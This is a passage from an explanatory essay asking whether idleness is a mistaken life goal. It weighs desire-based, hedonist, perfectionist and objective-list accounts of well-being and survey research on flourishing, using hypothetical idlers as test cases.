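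Rawls's other answer rests on a claim about human psychology, the Aristotelian Principle. Other things equal, people enjoy using their abilities, and they enjoy it more as the ability develops or the activity becomes more complex. Someone who can play both chess and checkers will generally prefer chess. Rawls pictures activities in chains, where each one uses all the skills of the one before plus some others. People tend to climb a chain until the strain of learning more outweighs the extra enjoyment, or until they need the time for something they like better. That is why people don't usually make an elaborate ritual out of lacing shoes, though a prisoner in a cell might. His evidence is mostly everyday observation, such as how games and religious practices grow more intricate and how children and animals play. He calls the principle a strong tendency that other motives can override.

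Rawls then imagines an exception, an intelligent man who supports himself by solving difficult mathematical problems for a fee but takes pleasure only in counting blades of grass in park squares and well-trimmed lawns. Rawls would first look for another explanation, such as that the man is neurotic and counts grass to avoid other people. But if it is the man's nature to enjoy this and nothing else, and there is no feasible way to change him, then a plan centred on counting grass is good for him. Rawls must accept this because he defines a person's good by the plan the person would choose, and the Aristotelian Principle only predicts what most people would choose.

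The same reasoning applies to the contented idler. If the principle is true, most people in her position would grow tired of idleness. She has 102 free hours a week, and like the prisoner she may start to elaborate whatever she does with them, for example by keeping notebooks on the birds in her garden. But this prediction could be wrong about her. If she would choose idleness with deliberative rationality, idleness is her good. Her case is easier to accept than the grass counter's, because many people can see the appeal of a free afternoon. Rawls also requires plans to be consistent with justice, so the supported idler could fail on those grounds even if his life suits him perfectly.

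### Which facts might change the idler's goal

Suppose the contented idler has saved her 390,000 and is about to begin her 25 years of idleness. Her fully informed adviser knows how those years will turn out.

Some facts would change her plan but not her goal. If prices rise by 2 per cent a year and her savings earn nothing, the money will last about twenty and a half years. She should then save for longer or live on less, but she has no reason to want something else. Similarly, if sitting still all day will damage her heart, she can take walks without making a project of them. If she has only ten years to live, she can spend 750 a week, and the case for stopping work gets stronger.

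Boredom is more serious because it bears on what she wants for its own sake. If she will love the first two years and be restless for the other 23, an adviser who had to live through those years would not want her to want them. He might want her to take two years off and then find an occupation, in which case her present goal is a mistake by her own standards.

Activities she has never tried are the hardest for her to assess. Even if she would have found teaching absorbing, that alone doesn't make idleness a mistake, because the adviser has to compare a life of teaching, including the marking and the early mornings, with the free time she would lose. Railton also allows that several quite different lives could be equally good for the same person. If teaching and idleness are equally good for her, she isn't wrong to choose idleness.

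If no fact would change her goal, then idleness is good for her according to Brandt, Railton and Rawls. A critic can doubt that she has considered everything, but the same doubt applies to her neighbour's career in law. The critic can also object on different grounds. Railton recommends calling cruel and philistine desires immoral or aesthetically worthless instead of insisting that they could never be part of anyone's good. He suspects that some people may need "not-very-appetizing things" to flourish. A critic who still thinks that idleness is bad for her has to reject desire theories and find a standard that does not depend on what she would want.

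The test is less reliable for the unwell idler. A depressed woman may know that visits from friends used to please her, picture one vividly, and feel nothing. If so, Brandt's procedure would count her lack of desire as rational. Railton improves the adviser's knowledge, imagination and reasoning but says nothing about mood, so her adviser might be depressed too. He could reply that the adviser would know how she will feel after treatment for depression, and that this would usually make the adviser want it for her. It probably would, but only if the adviser still cares how she feels. A similar doubt applies to the discouraged idler, since facts alone may not revive desires lost through a lack of options.

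### Whether one adviser could know every life

All these tests assume that there is such a thing as being fully informed about one's possible lives. David Velleman (1988) questions this assumption in his discussion of Brandt. A person can picture the same fact in more than one way, and her desires may depend on which picture she uses. The idler might imagine an ordinary Wednesday in her tenth year as sunlight moving across a wall or as a clock ticking in an empty kitchen. Both pictures could be accurate, and Velleman argues that asking for an "ideally vivid" one does not determine which to use. Gloor's weekend at home, which is cosy or boring depending on the description, is another example.

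David Sobel raised a different objection in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994). To compare lives, the adviser has to know what each is like from the inside, and written reports may not convey that. If she instead lived each life in turn, her verdict could depend on the order, because idle years would feel different after twenty years as a surgeon than before them. Some lives, perhaps a sheltered village life, would also lose what makes them good if she remembered the alternatives. She could forget each life before starting the next and recover all the memories at the end, but Sobel doubted that anyone could compare so many lives sensibly after such a shock. He also worried that an adviser with perfect knowledge might look down on ordinary life as people look down on life with severe brain damage, and conclude that the actual person would be better off dead.

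Railton had foreseen part of the problem. He suggested that a person could reach the adviser's state through a series of small changes in belief, each with a fairly definite effect on desire. Lonnie would clearly stop wanting to act on his desire for milk if he learned what milk would do to him. But Railton admitted that this works only if the order of the changes makes no difference, and he called that "a big 'if'". Sobel's argument gives reasons to think the order often matters.

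Connie Rosati added in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good* (1995) that appreciating a life can require a particular character. A restless, competitive person may be unable to feel what is good about a quiet decade, and a placid person may miss what is good about winning elections. If the adviser must have both characters, it is unclear whether she is still a version of the idler, or why the idler should defer to her.

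A defender can reply that the adviser only needs to know how the idler would respond to each life, without sharing the response. Railton can add that facts about the idler make a life good for her, and that the adviser is just a way of describing those facts. But the adviser was also supposed to determine which facts count and how much. If there is no definite answer to what the adviser would want for the idler, the theory has no definite answer to what is good for her. The objections are much weaker against a modest use of the test, in which the idler compares idleness with two or three realistic alternatives and asks whether some particular fact would change her mind.

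### Experiences that change what a person wants

L. A. Paul argued in *Transformative Experience* (2014) that some choices don't allow even this modest comparison. No one can know what a durian tastes like without trying one. Paul thinks having a first child is similar, so a woman deciding whether to have one can't work out how much she would value it by imagining it. In Paul's view, having the child would also change the values on which she based the choice.

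A long period of idleness could also change what a person values. At forty, the contented idler may care a good deal about being useful. After ten idle years she may care much more about peace and quiet, and be glad of the change. Her adviser knows both sets of values, but it isn't obvious which the advice should serve. Railton ties a person's good at a given time to facts that hold at that time, and leaves aside how interests change over the years. Rawls says that people choose among their future desires in the light of their present ones, but also that a person's later self should be able to affirm the plan. Present desires and later approval can conflict. The idler at forty might reject a plan because it would make her indifferent to achievement, though at fifty she would approve of it for the same reason.

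One response is to ask people who have already stopped work how they found it. Paul objects that someone who relies entirely on such evidence is no longer choosing from their own point of view. She proposes that people facing such a choice should ask whether they want to discover what the new life is like and who they will become.

Unlike parenthood, idleness allows a trial. Six months would cost the idler 7,800 and show her whether she can stand having nothing planned, although it may still feel like a long holiday and give her little idea of what the tenth year would be like.

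### Whether desires need improving at all

David Enoch asked in *Why Idealize?* (2005) what entitles desire theorists to prefer informed desires to actual ones. People trust an accurate watch because it tracks the time, which doesn't depend on the watch. If some lives were good independently of anyone's desires, better information would help people detect which ones, and informed desires would deserve trust for the same reason. But desire theorists can't use this justification, because they hold that desires make things good.

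Railton observes that someone who wonders whether she really ought to want something usually suspects that she doesn't know enough about it, and that learning what she would want with full information would ease or deepen her worry. That is a fair description of how people think, but realists can accept it and explain that people seek information to find out what is good. Zhuang (2025), in *An Objection to Railton's Full-Information Analysis of Non-Moral Value*, argues on separate grounds that Railton's account will struggle to achieve all its aims.

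Sobel's *Subjectivism and Idealization* (2009) argues that information gives a person a more accurate idea of what she is choosing between. Lonnie wants a drink that will settle his stomach, and the milk in front of him won't do that. The idler has the final word on whether idleness matters to her, but only if she is picturing idleness as it would really be, rather than imagining that it would always feel like the first two weeks. This gives desire theorists a reason to correct false pictures of the options without assuming that anything is good independently of desire. It does less to justify giving the adviser superhuman powers of imagination, and it helps less in choosing between two accurate pictures of the same option.

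Chris Heathwood instead defends judging a person's good by her actual desires. In *The Problem of Defective Desires* (2005), he argues that satisfying an ill-informed desire is good for the person in itself but can be bad for her overall, because it frustrates other desires she has or will have. Lonnie gets a small benefit from the milk he wants, then spends a day wanting very badly to feel better. Heathwood can therefore explain why Lonnie should have drunk something else without appealing to a better-informed adviser.

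The same reasoning covers most of what could go wrong for the idler. If she is bored for 23 years, she will have frustrated desires throughout. If she would have loved teaching, a life of teaching would have contained more satisfied desires, even though she never wants to teach in the life she has. Her goal can therefore be a mistake on Heathwood's theory, which compares the desires she would actually have in each life.

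But adding up satisfied desires across lives brings back the problem of Parfit's addict, who has so many of them. In later work Heathwood counts only desires whose object genuinely appeals to the person, which excludes the urge to turn on radios in Quinn's example and a joyless craving for a drug. A harder case is someone who could acquire many shallow, easily satisfied enthusiasms. If each one really appeals to him, the theory implies that they improve his life and that an idler with a few calm desires might be worse off. Heathwood avoids the difficulties about the adviser, but he needs some way to compare a few deep desires with many shallow ones.

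### Whether to plan a life

Rawls uses the ideal plan to measure a person's good, not to tell people to spend their lives planning. A lucky person could follow it without ever thinking about it. Rawls sees nothing irrational in disliking deliberation, provided one accepts the consequences. Even deciding to have no plan and take things as they come is, in theory, a plan, and it may or may not be rational.

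Mintoff defends actual planning. He admits that an easy-going man might drift into a job, a marriage and a town that all suit him, but says it would be unwise to count on such luck. His main argument compares planning a life to planning a day. People who want to do several things in a day decide roughly what matters most, since otherwise they do all of them badly. Their largest aims also compete, over much longer periods and with more at stake, so they have the same reason to plan. A plan can have several aims rather than a single one like wealth. A triathlete paces each of the swim, ride and run with the other two in mind, and a person can similarly fit a career and a family into one plan.

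Charles Larmore rejected this ideal in *The Idea of a Life Plan* (1999). He argued that being surprised by a good we did not expect is part of what makes life worth living, and that experience keeps changing our idea of what is good for us, so nobody can ever plan a whole life. Mintoff replies that a plan can be stable and still open to revision when something important happens. He also doubts that surprise is worth so much. A person who discovers at sixty that she loves physics may be delighted, but she would have been better off discovering it at twenty. Philosophical Disquisitions' *Once in a Lifetime* (2019) suggests that the two views are closer than they seem, since both expect people to experiment when young and settle down later.

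Michael Slote objected that love matters enormously but nobody can plan it. Mintoff answers that a plan can regulate an activity without being the motive for it. A father who lets his daughter eat sweets is not the reason she eats them, but he would stop her if they were harming her. A life plan can include an idle afternoon in the same way. The idler lies in the grass because she likes it, and would turn to her plan only if something needed her attention, such as a leaking roof.

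In *Plans, Open Future and the Prospects for a Good Life*, Steinfath (2023) accepts that modern life requires a lot of planning but denies that planning should be central to how people understand themselves. Someone who is always planning treats the present as preparation for the future. When she reaches one goal she needs another, which he thinks is more likely to lead to burn-out than to happiness. He thinks it matters more what kind of person someone is, such as a generous person or a good teacher. These "ways of being" develop gradually and have no end point, and acquiring them changes people too much for them to picture the result beforehand.

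His argument fits idleness well. People don't complete an idle afternoon the way they complete a degree, and a woman who spends hers checking whether the 25 years are on schedule isn't really idle. But the contented idler has those afternoons only because she spent fifteen years carrying out a plan. The blog post *Deliberation, rationality, and reasoning* compares life planning to steering by a compass rather than a detailed map, and that looser kind of planning may be all she needs once she has stopped working.

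Mintoff recommends starting from the ready-made lives that a stable society offers, because other people's experience of them shows what to expect. Philosophical Disquisitions raises the concern that people who don't plan slide into these standard lives without choosing them. Most standard lives also combine work with a family and leave idleness until retirement, so there is plenty of evidence about careers and much less about stopping work at forty. Someone who follows Mintoff's advice may therefore reject idleness mainly because few people she knows have tried it.

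## Judging a goal by a standard of flourishing

A critic who thinks idleness is bad for a contented idler, even one who would still want to be idle if fully informed, must judge her life by something other than what she wants. Hedonists judge it by how pleasant it is. Perfectionists judge it by how well it develops the capacities central to human nature, and objective list theorists by whether it contains certain goods, such as knowledge and friendship. Both groups often call what they are judging flourishing, which means living and functioning well as a human being.

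### Hedonism and the oyster

Hedonism about well-being is the view that a life goes well to the extent that its pleasure outweighs its pain. Jeremy Bentham, the English utilitarian, measured a pleasure mainly by its duration and intensity. On this view, getting what one wants matters only because it is often pleasant. If the idler would enjoy 25 years of teaching more than 25 years of idleness, she has the wrong goal, even if she would still choose idleness after learning this.

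Hedonists don't object to idleness in itself, because a pleasant afternoon on the grass counts for as much as an equally pleasant one spent finishing a novel. They also have a simpler answer than desire theorists about the unwell idler, because it doesn't depend on what she would want if she were better informed. A hedonist needs to know only that her days are miserable and that treatment would make them less so.

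In *Mill on Utilitarianism* (1997), Roger Crisp imagines a soul in heaven choosing between two lives on Earth. One is the life of the composer Joseph Haydn, who is successful, cheerful and popular and dies at 77. The other is the life of an oyster, which feels only mild pleasure, like someone floating very drunk in a warm bath. An angel offers to make the oyster's life as long as the soul likes.

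If the value of a life is the intensity of its pleasure multiplied by its duration, an oyster that lives long enough has a better life than the composer Haydn. Suppose Haydn has 1,000 units of pleasure a year for 77 years, and the oyster has one unit a year. Haydn's total is 77,000, so the oyster overtakes him after 77,000 years. If its pleasure were fainter, it would only need to live longer. Yet many people would choose Haydn's life however long the oyster's lasted, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* notes.

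Some hedonists accept that the oyster's life becomes better if it lasts long enough, and they can add that nobody can really picture 77,000 years. John Stuart Mill instead held that some pleasures are better in quality, so that no amount of basic animal pleasure could match the pleasure of reading Shakespeare. He thought people who know both kinds can judge between them. The usual objection is that if reading Shakespeare is better because it is more pleasant, Bentham's measure already covers it, and if it is better because it is nobler, something besides pleasure makes a life good.

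Crisp's example of Haydn and the oyster only suggests that mild pleasure can't make up for the lack of everything else. The idler has much that the oyster lacks, including memories and friends, though her afternoons may seem closer to its life than to Haydn's. Haydn's advantage isn't all due to work either, since Crisp also gives him plenty of field sports. By Mill's test, the idler is quite a good judge of work and idleness because she has worked full time for fifteen years and has also been idle, while most of the neighbours who disapprove have tried only one of the two.

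### The experience machine

Robert Nozick's objection in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) applies to any view on which only experiences matter. He imagines a machine that can give people whatever experiences they like for the rest of their lives, such as writing a great novel. They would float in a tank without knowing it. If well-being were only pleasant experience, everyone should plug in, but Nozick thought this would be a mistake. People want to do certain things, not just to feel as if they were doing them. They also want to be a certain kind of person, and someone in a tank is neither brave nor kind. The machine would also confine them to a reality that other people had made.

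People may be reluctant to plug in for other reasons, such as a dislike of drastic change. Felipe De Brigard tested this in *If You Like It, Does It Matter If It's Real?* (2010) by asking students to imagine learning that they were already on such a machine and could leave. When he told them nothing about the life outside, close to half chose to stay. That weakens Nozick's example, though many of those who chose to leave presumably did care about reality.

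Hedonists can also explain why people are reluctant to enter the experience machine without accepting that they would lose anything valuable by entering it. People who constantly try to maximise their own pleasure find it hard to lose themselves in a book or a game, so they may get more pleasure if they believe that such activities matter in themselves. That belief would be useful even if it were false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy regards this as the hedonists' best reply and warns against dismissing their view after only a quick look at the machine.

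Desire theorists can explain why plugging into the experience machine would be bad for most people, since someone who wants to write a novel doesn't get what she wants by hallucinating that she wrote one. But if the contented idler's only final goal is to feel calm, the machine could give her that, and a desire theorist would have to agree that she loses nothing. Anyone who thinks she would still lose something believes that some things are good for her whether she wants them or not.

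### Aristotle's function argument

Aristotle argued for a standard of this kind in the *Nicomachean Ethics* (I.7). The argument turns on the Greek word *ergon*, which translators usually render as "function" but which also means work or characteristic activity. It runs roughly as follows:

1. If something has a characteristic activity, its good lies in performing that activity well, as a flautist's good lies in playing the flute well.
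2. Human beings have a characteristic activity. Carpenters and shoemakers have one, and so do eyes, hands and feet, so it would be strange if a human being as such had none.
3. This activity must be peculiar to human beings. Nutrition and growth don't qualify, because plants share them, and neither does perception, because animals share it.
4. That leaves activity that involves reason.
5. A good harpist does the same thing as any other harpist but does it well, which means doing it with the excellence, or virtue, that belongs to it.
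6. The human good is therefore rational activity in accordance with virtue. It also takes a complete life, since one swallow does not make a summer.

To support the second premise, Aristotle asks whether nature could have left human beings without any function. His adjective, *argos*, literally means "without work" and is the ordinary Greek word for "idle". So the argument assumes that human beings are not idle by nature. Its conclusion also concerns activity. Aristotle says that a man could have every virtue and sleep through his whole life, and that nobody would call him happy.

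The contented idler doesn't need a job to meet this standard, because people can reason well and act generously without being paid. She could spend an afternoon working out why the swifts left early, or helping a friend through a divorce. But if she spent every afternoon dozing, Aristotle would say she was living badly, however much she liked it.

Critics reject several of the premises. A carpenter has a function because people want things made of wood, and an eye has one because it serves the body, but it isn't obvious what a whole human being is for. In *Morality* (1972), Bernard Williams attacked the appeal to what is unique to humans, since humans are also the only animals that light fires or kill things for fun. The argument also seems to rest on a confusion between being a good example of a human being and having a life that is good for oneself. Someone could agree that virtuous people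 are the best examples and still insist that his own good consists in pleasure, power or honour.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that Aristotle doesn't rely on the argument alone. Much of the *Ethics* describes virtuous and vicious people, and a reader may conclude from these portraits that the virtuous ones are better off. This is a reasonable way to argue, but the persuasion then depends on the portraits, and a sympathetic portrait of an idler could persuade someone that the idler is better off.

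### Two modern versions of perfectionism

Thomas Hurka's *Perfectionism* (1993) drops Aristotle's claim that the human good must be unique to human beings. Hurka defines human nature as the properties that are essential to human beings and that only living things can have. This excludes trivial properties such as taking up space. The remaining properties are having a certain kind of body, being able to form reasoned beliefs, and being able to act on reasoned intentions. In a good life, he argues, a person develops all of these to a high degree through physical activity, knowledge and achievement.

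Hurka grades knowledge and achievement by how far they extend and how much they organise. Knowing a law of physics that explains thousands of other facts is worth more than knowing how many blades of grass are in a park square. Similarly, an aim that stretches over years and gives many smaller aims their purpose is worth more than an isolated one. The contented idler therefore did rather well by Hurka's standard during the fifteen years she spent saving 390,000, because that single aim governed thousands of her decisions. Her score falls once she stops work and has little left to organise, so the working years she was trying to escape rank above the idle years that followed.

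Hurka presents perfectionism as an account of which lives are good, not of what is good for the people who live them, though other philosophers use it as a theory of well-being. He is suspicious of the phrase "good for" and has since revived an objection to it by G. E. Moore, who thought that "my own good" could only mean something good that I happen to have. So an idler could accept Hurka's verdict that her life is less excellent than a physicist's and still deny that she has made a mistake about her own well-being.

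In *What Is Good and Why* (2007), Richard Kraut begins his account of what is good for people with plants and animals. It is good for a tree to grow strong roots and bad for it to be stunted, whether or not anyone benefits from the tree. In the same way, Kraut argues, human beings flourish by developing their physical, sensory, intellectual, emotional and social powers and enjoying their use. Enjoyment is part of the standard, so a brilliant lawyer who hates her work isn't flourishing in it.

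Kraut's view is more favorable to idleness than Hurka's. Listening to birds uses the senses, and a long lunch with friends uses emotional and social powers, even if neither achieves anything further. But some of an idler's powers may wither. If she gradually stops reading and seeing people, Kraut can say that her life is getting worse even though she doesn't mind.

Inferring well-being from nature is harder for people than the comparison with trees suggests. A tree has no preferences or feelings that could compete with growth as a measure of how well it is doing, whereas the idler has both. People also differ more than trees of one species do. Humans are generally sociable, but spending more time in company may not be good for a naturally solitary woman. And people are naturally capable of cruelty as well as kindness. Hurka can reply that cruelty isn't essential to human beings, but a long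 and well-organised fraud would still exercise the practical reasoning that he values. Perfectionists can refine their account of human nature to exclude such cases, but the more they do so, the more they seem to have chosen the account to fit the activities they already knew were good.

### Who writes the list

Objective list theorists can name the goods without a theory of human nature. *The Elements of Well-Being* gives a typical list: pleasure, knowledge of important matters, friendship, significant achievement and autonomy. On such a view, a person could have plenty of pleasure and get nearly everything she wants, yet still have a poor life because it lacks the other goods. The contented idler has pleasure and autonomy and may well have friends, but significant achievement is more doubtful, unless saving the money counts.

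John Finnis and Martha Nussbaum have produced two of the best-known lists. Finnis, a legal philosopher, names seven basic goods in *Natural Law and Natural Rights* (1980). Nussbaum names ten "central capabilities" in *Women and Human Development* (2000). A capability is a real opportunity to do or be something. The lists overlap a good deal, as this rough pairing shows:

| Finnis's basic goods | Nussbaum's closest capabilities |
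|---|---|
| Life | Life; bodily health; bodily integrity |
| Knowledge | Senses, imagination and thought |
| Aesthetic experience | Senses, imagination and thought |
| Play | Play |
| Sociability (friendship) | Affiliation; emotions |
| Practical reasonableness | Practical reason |
| Religion | No separate item, but religious freedom comes under practical reason |
| No equivalent | Living with other species; control over one's environment |

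Both lists include play, which Finnis defines as activity with no point beyond itself, and neither includes work as a separate good. Finnis doesn't rank his goods, and he accepts that nobody can pursue them all equally. The idler may therefore devote herself to play and aesthetic experience, as a scholar devotes himself to knowledge, but she may not treat the other goods as worthless just because she has no taste for them. Finnis also expects people to have a coherent plan of life, which she has. But if she literally does nothing all day, her days seem to contain none of the seven goods except life itself.

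Nussbaum would not require her to use her capabilities at all. Nussbaum points out that a person who fasts has food and chooses not to eat it, while a starving person has no choice. She also says that someone with opportunities for play may choose to be a workaholic, which is different from having no time to play after a full day's paid work and all the housework. She protects the opportunity and not its use because people hold different views about how to live, and she thinks pushing everyone into the same activities would fail to respect them. She makes exceptions, notably for children, who need schooling to have the adult capabilities later.

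Nussbaum's distinction separates two of the idlers who spend their days in the same way. The contented idler could work and doesn't, just as someone fasting could eat and doesn't. The discouraged idler never had much of a chance, so Nussbaum's complaint is about his circumstances rather than his goal. But her list covers only what every society owes its members, not everything that makes a life go well, so the contented idler can't learn from it whether she is using her opportunities wisely.

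Finnis thinks that the basic goods are self-evident, and that anyone who argues seriously against the value of knowledge contradicts himself, since he evidently thinks the truth about knowledge is worth having. This argument works only against people who argue. An idler who ignores the question has not contradicted herself. The argument also shows at most that some truths are worth having, not that her life is worse for knowing little chemistry.

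Most list theorists rely on considered judgment instead. They imagine two lives that differ in one respect, such as whether a man's friends are loyal or merely pretending, and ask which is better for him. A list is incomplete if something not on it would improve a life. Critics suspect that these judgments reflect the tastes of the people making them, and professional philosophers are unusually fond of knowledge and achievement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers that hedonists and desire theorists have nothing firmer to go on, because they too must judge whether pleasure or satisfied desire is what makes a life good. That is true, but particular items on the list may still reflect philosophers' tastes. Nearly everyone would include friendship, but people disagree much more about achievement, the item that counts most against the idler.

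### Goods that leave a person cold

Something can be on every list of what is good for people and still mean nothing to a particular person. In *Facts and Values* (1986), Railton argued that whatever is good for someone must be something he would find at least somewhat attractive if he were rational and aware, because a supposed good that could never engage him would have nothing to do with him. Philosophers call this requirement the resonance constraint. By Railton's standard, relatives who tell the idler that a seat on the parish council would enrich her life are wrong if no amount of reflection could make her care about it.

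List theorists can try to meet this demand by choosing their items carefully. In *A Fresh Start for the Objective-List Theory of Well-Being* (2013), Guy Fletcher proposes a list that includes achievement, friendship, happiness, pleasure and self-respect, and argues that nobody can have any of these without some favourable attitude. A man who feels nothing for anybody has no friends in the relevant sense, and nobody achieves something they didn't aim at. On this list, a promotion the idler never wanted would not count as her achievement.

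But the demand may be too strong. The unwell idler is currently indifferent to visits from friends, yet it seems odd to conclude that they do her no good. Since a depressed woman can be rational and aware, Railton would also have to imagine her without the depression. He would then need a reason to treat the depressed woman's indifference as a distortion and the contented idler's indifference to the parish council as part of who she is.

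Hybrid theories make the person's response part of the standard. Parfit suggested that pleasure in worthless things and worthwhile activity without pleasure may each have little value, but that taking pleasure in worthwhile activity can be very good for someone. Susan Wolf and Joseph Raz defend related views, on which a person has to care about, or wholeheartedly pursue, something that deserves it.

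A simple way to model this is to multiply an activity's worth by how much the person likes it, scoring each from 0 to 10. Suppose a job as a surgeon scores 8 for worth, but the idler's liking for it scores 0. Surgery then contributes nothing to her well-being. If idleness scores 3 for worth and 9 for liking, its product is 27. A teaching job that scores 7 for worth and 5 for liking has a product of 35, so it would be better for her, though she likes it much less. Nobody can really measure these things, but the model shows how hybrid theories change the argument. Her critics have to find something that is not only worthwhile but also welcome to her, and its product must be higher than that of idleness.

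Hybrid theories still need a list to supply the scores for worth. If worth can be zero, they also have the awkward implication that a harmless but pointless pleasure does nothing for a person, so the grass counter's happy mornings would be no better for him than boredom.

In *The Pursuit of Unhappiness* (2008), Daniel Haybron argues that people flourish largely by fulfilling their own individual natures, especially their emotional natures, rather than by meeting a standard drawn from a list of goods or from the nature of the species. People differ in what makes them anxious or at ease, flat or absorbed, and they don't choose these dispositions. Haybron imagines Angela, a distinguished diplomat who could either retire early to a villa in Tuscany or take on another demanding assignment. The assignment would make fuller use of her abilities and virtues, but Haybron denies that this alone would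 make it better for her, since she might be happier in Tuscany.

On Haybron's view, the contented idler may be right that idleness suits her, but she can also be mistaken. If she temperamentally needs pressure and company, she will grow tense or listless without them, whatever she believes about herself. A critic would have to show from her moods over several years that idleness doesn't suit her, and could not infer this from facts about human beings in general. Haybron also requires that the happiness be authentic, so cheerfulness that depends on delusion or manipulation would not fully count.

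### Measuring flourishing

Psychologists and epidemiologists have tried to measure flourishing by asking people about their lives. *The Global Flourishing Study* (VanderWeele, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) defines it as the degree to which everything in a person's life is going well, including the person's surroundings. Its index has two questions each on happiness, health, meaning, character, relationships and financial security. An earlier paper, *Human Flourishing in Cross Cultural Settings* (Wȩziak-Białowolska, McNeely and VanderWeele, 2019), examined the same measure, with and without the financial questions, among 8,873 people in five countries.

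Respondents answer each question from 0 to 10, and the index is the average of their answers. One question asks how satisfied they are with life as a whole, and another asks how often they worry about normal monthly living expenses. For character, they rate how true it is that they always act to promote good, and that they can always give up some happiness now for greater happiness later. The contented idler spent fifteen years putting off happiness in this way, so she could give herself a high score on that last question, while an equally happy idler who had inherited the money might not.

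The first wave of the study surveyed 202,898 people in 22 countries, mostly in 2023. Averaged across the countries, retired people scored 7.32, the self-employed 7.28, employees 7.20, and unemployed people looking for work 6.51. None of these groups corresponds to the contented idler. The unemployed people want a job and can't find one. Retired people are mostly older, and their higher score may partly reflect age, since scores rise with age in many countries. The discouraged idler, who has stopped looking for work, would probably come under "none of these/other", which averaged 6.69, but a contented idler of forty might too.

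The gap between employees and the unemployed also varies widely, from 1.50 points in the United States to 0.09 in Kenya. What makes unemployment bad for people evidently depends a great deal on where they live. Because these figures compare different people at one time, they don't show what would happen to a person who stopped work. Later waves follow the same people and could help show this. *Cohort update* (2026) describes the second and third waves.

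Suppose the idler scores herself 9 on ten of the twelve questions but only 3 on understanding her purpose in life and 3 on always promoting good. Her average is 8.0, higher than every national average in the study except Indonesia's, 8.10. If the index included only the four questions on meaning and character, she would score 6.0. Her life is the same in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from the choice of questions. VanderWeele and colleagues acknowledge that there is no unique way to divide up flourishing and that other researchers may group the questions differently. Even broad questions about a whole life don't all measure the same thing. *Life Satisfaction is More Strongly Correlated with Flourishing Than Cantril's Ladder* compares life satisfaction with Cantril's ladder, which asks people to place their lives between the worst and the best possible.

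### Intrinsic and extrinsic aspirations

Other psychologists have studied goals directly using self-determination theory, which holds that people have basic psychological needs for autonomy, competence and close relations with others. They call goals "intrinsic" if pursuing them tends to satisfy these needs, and "extrinsic" if the goals depend on rewards or other people's approval. Their standard questionnaire, the Aspiration Index, covers four intrinsic goals (personal growth, relationships, community and health) and three extrinsic ones (wealth, fame and image).

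*A Meta-Analysis of the Dark Side of the American Dream* (Bradshaw, Conigrave and colleagues, 2022) pooled 105 studies that used this questionnaire, with 70,110 participants. Intrinsic aspirations had a correlation of 0.24 with well-being and −0.11 with ill-being, which includes depression and anxiety. A correlation of 0 means no linear relationship, and 1 means a perfect one. The simple average of a person's extrinsic aspirations had a tiny correlation with well-being, 0.07.

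The result changes when researchers score how highly a person rates extrinsic goals relative to all their goals. In an example from Bradshaw and colleagues, a person rates wealth, fame and image at 5, 6 and 7, and four intrinsic goals at 4, 3, 4 and 3. The extrinsic average is 6 and the average of all seven is 4.57, so the relative score is 1.43. These relative scores correlated with well-being at −0.22.

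Because the questionnaire has three extrinsic goals and four intrinsic ones, subtracting the averages in this way always gives

relative score = 4/7 × (extrinsic average − intrinsic average).

A high score can therefore mean that someone cares a lot about money or that he cares little about friends and growth. The pooled figures suggest that caring little about friends and growth contributes a good deal to the score's negative correlation with well-being. If the intrinsic and extrinsic averages have equal variance, correlate with well-being as given above, and correlate at 0.24 with each other, the relative score would correlate with well-being at about −0.14, even though wanting wealth, fame and beauty had a slightly positive correlation with well-being.

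The evidence on relative scores is also limited. It comes from 14 studies with 2,216 participants, nearly all with North American samples, so it does little to show that the effect is universal. Only 12 of the 105 studies followed people over time, and just one of those tried to change their goals. In that experiment, participants who learned the difference between the two kinds of goal and spent four weeks reflecting on their intrinsic ones gained in well-being compared with a control group. In the other studies, goals could affect well-being or well-being could affect goals, and Bradshaw and colleagues think both probably happen.

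They also conclude that striving for goals of any kind seems better than lacking motivation. This doesn't clearly count against idleness, which isn't one of the seven goals and doesn't fit the definition of an extrinsic goal, since it doesn't depend on anyone's approval. A contented idler who wants free time for her friends and her health could score high on intrinsic aspirations. But if she rated all seven goals low, her answers would look the same as those of the unwell idler, who wants nothing at all.

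### Why a correlation cannot settle one person's case

Researchers must decide what to count as well-being before they can correlate it with a kind of goal. The meta-analysis included measures of mood, life satisfaction, self-esteem, purpose and the satisfaction of psychological needs. A hedonist would accept the measures of mood but would regard a sense of purpose as, at best, a cause of pleasure. If researchers count close relationships as a psychological need, and therefore as part of well-being, people who aim at close relationships will tend to score well partly because of the definition. The definition may be right, but the correlation can't show that it is, because a philosopher who disputes the definition will dispute the measure too.

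Even with an agreed measure, a correlation of 0.24 is a weak guide to any one person's well-being. If both scores follow a normal distribution, about 58 of every 100 people with above-average intrinsic aspirations also have above-average well-being. In the Global Flourishing Study, people who attend religious services more than once a week scored 7.67 on average, and people who never attend scored 6.86. That gap of 0.81 is larger than the 0.69 gap between employees and the unemployed, but few people would take it as proof that a contented atheist's way of life is a mistake.

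Such figures are still useful to someone who hasn't yet chosen. A woman of forty who knows little about whether idleness would suit her has reason to consider how it has gone for people like her. After several idle years, her own state of mind and friendships are better evidence than the averages, though she still has to decide how much each matters.

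## Is idleness a bad goal?

Some philosophers have attacked idleness and a few have defended it, but they often mean different things by the word. People lying in hammocks could all look idle and yet be doing different things.

### Six people in hammocks

A nurse who lies down between two night shifts so that she can get through the second is resting. Scripter, in *Meaningful Rest*, defines rest as a "rejuvenating suspension of our projects", and the nurse plans to resume hers at nine.

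A retired judge listens to a Bach cello suite with the score open on his chest. Aristotle would call this leisure (*scholē* in Greek), time for activities worth doing for their own sake. He thought people work in order to have leisure, and he distinguished it from amusement, which he regarded as a kind of rest.

A maths teacher goes over the proof that there are infinitely many primes. She has known it for years but likes seeing why it must be true. This is contemplation, which Aristotle thought was the best use of leisure. Philosophy Now's *In Defense of Idleness* instead counts thinking, observing and casual reading as doing nothing. Its example is Henry David Thoreau, who sat among the trees at Walden from morning until evening and noted that he had accomplished nothing memorable.

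A man who lies around when his tax return is due at midnight is procrastinating. He still intends to fill it in, so lying there conflicts with one of his own aims. He would be procrastinating just as much if he got up and cleaned the oven instead.

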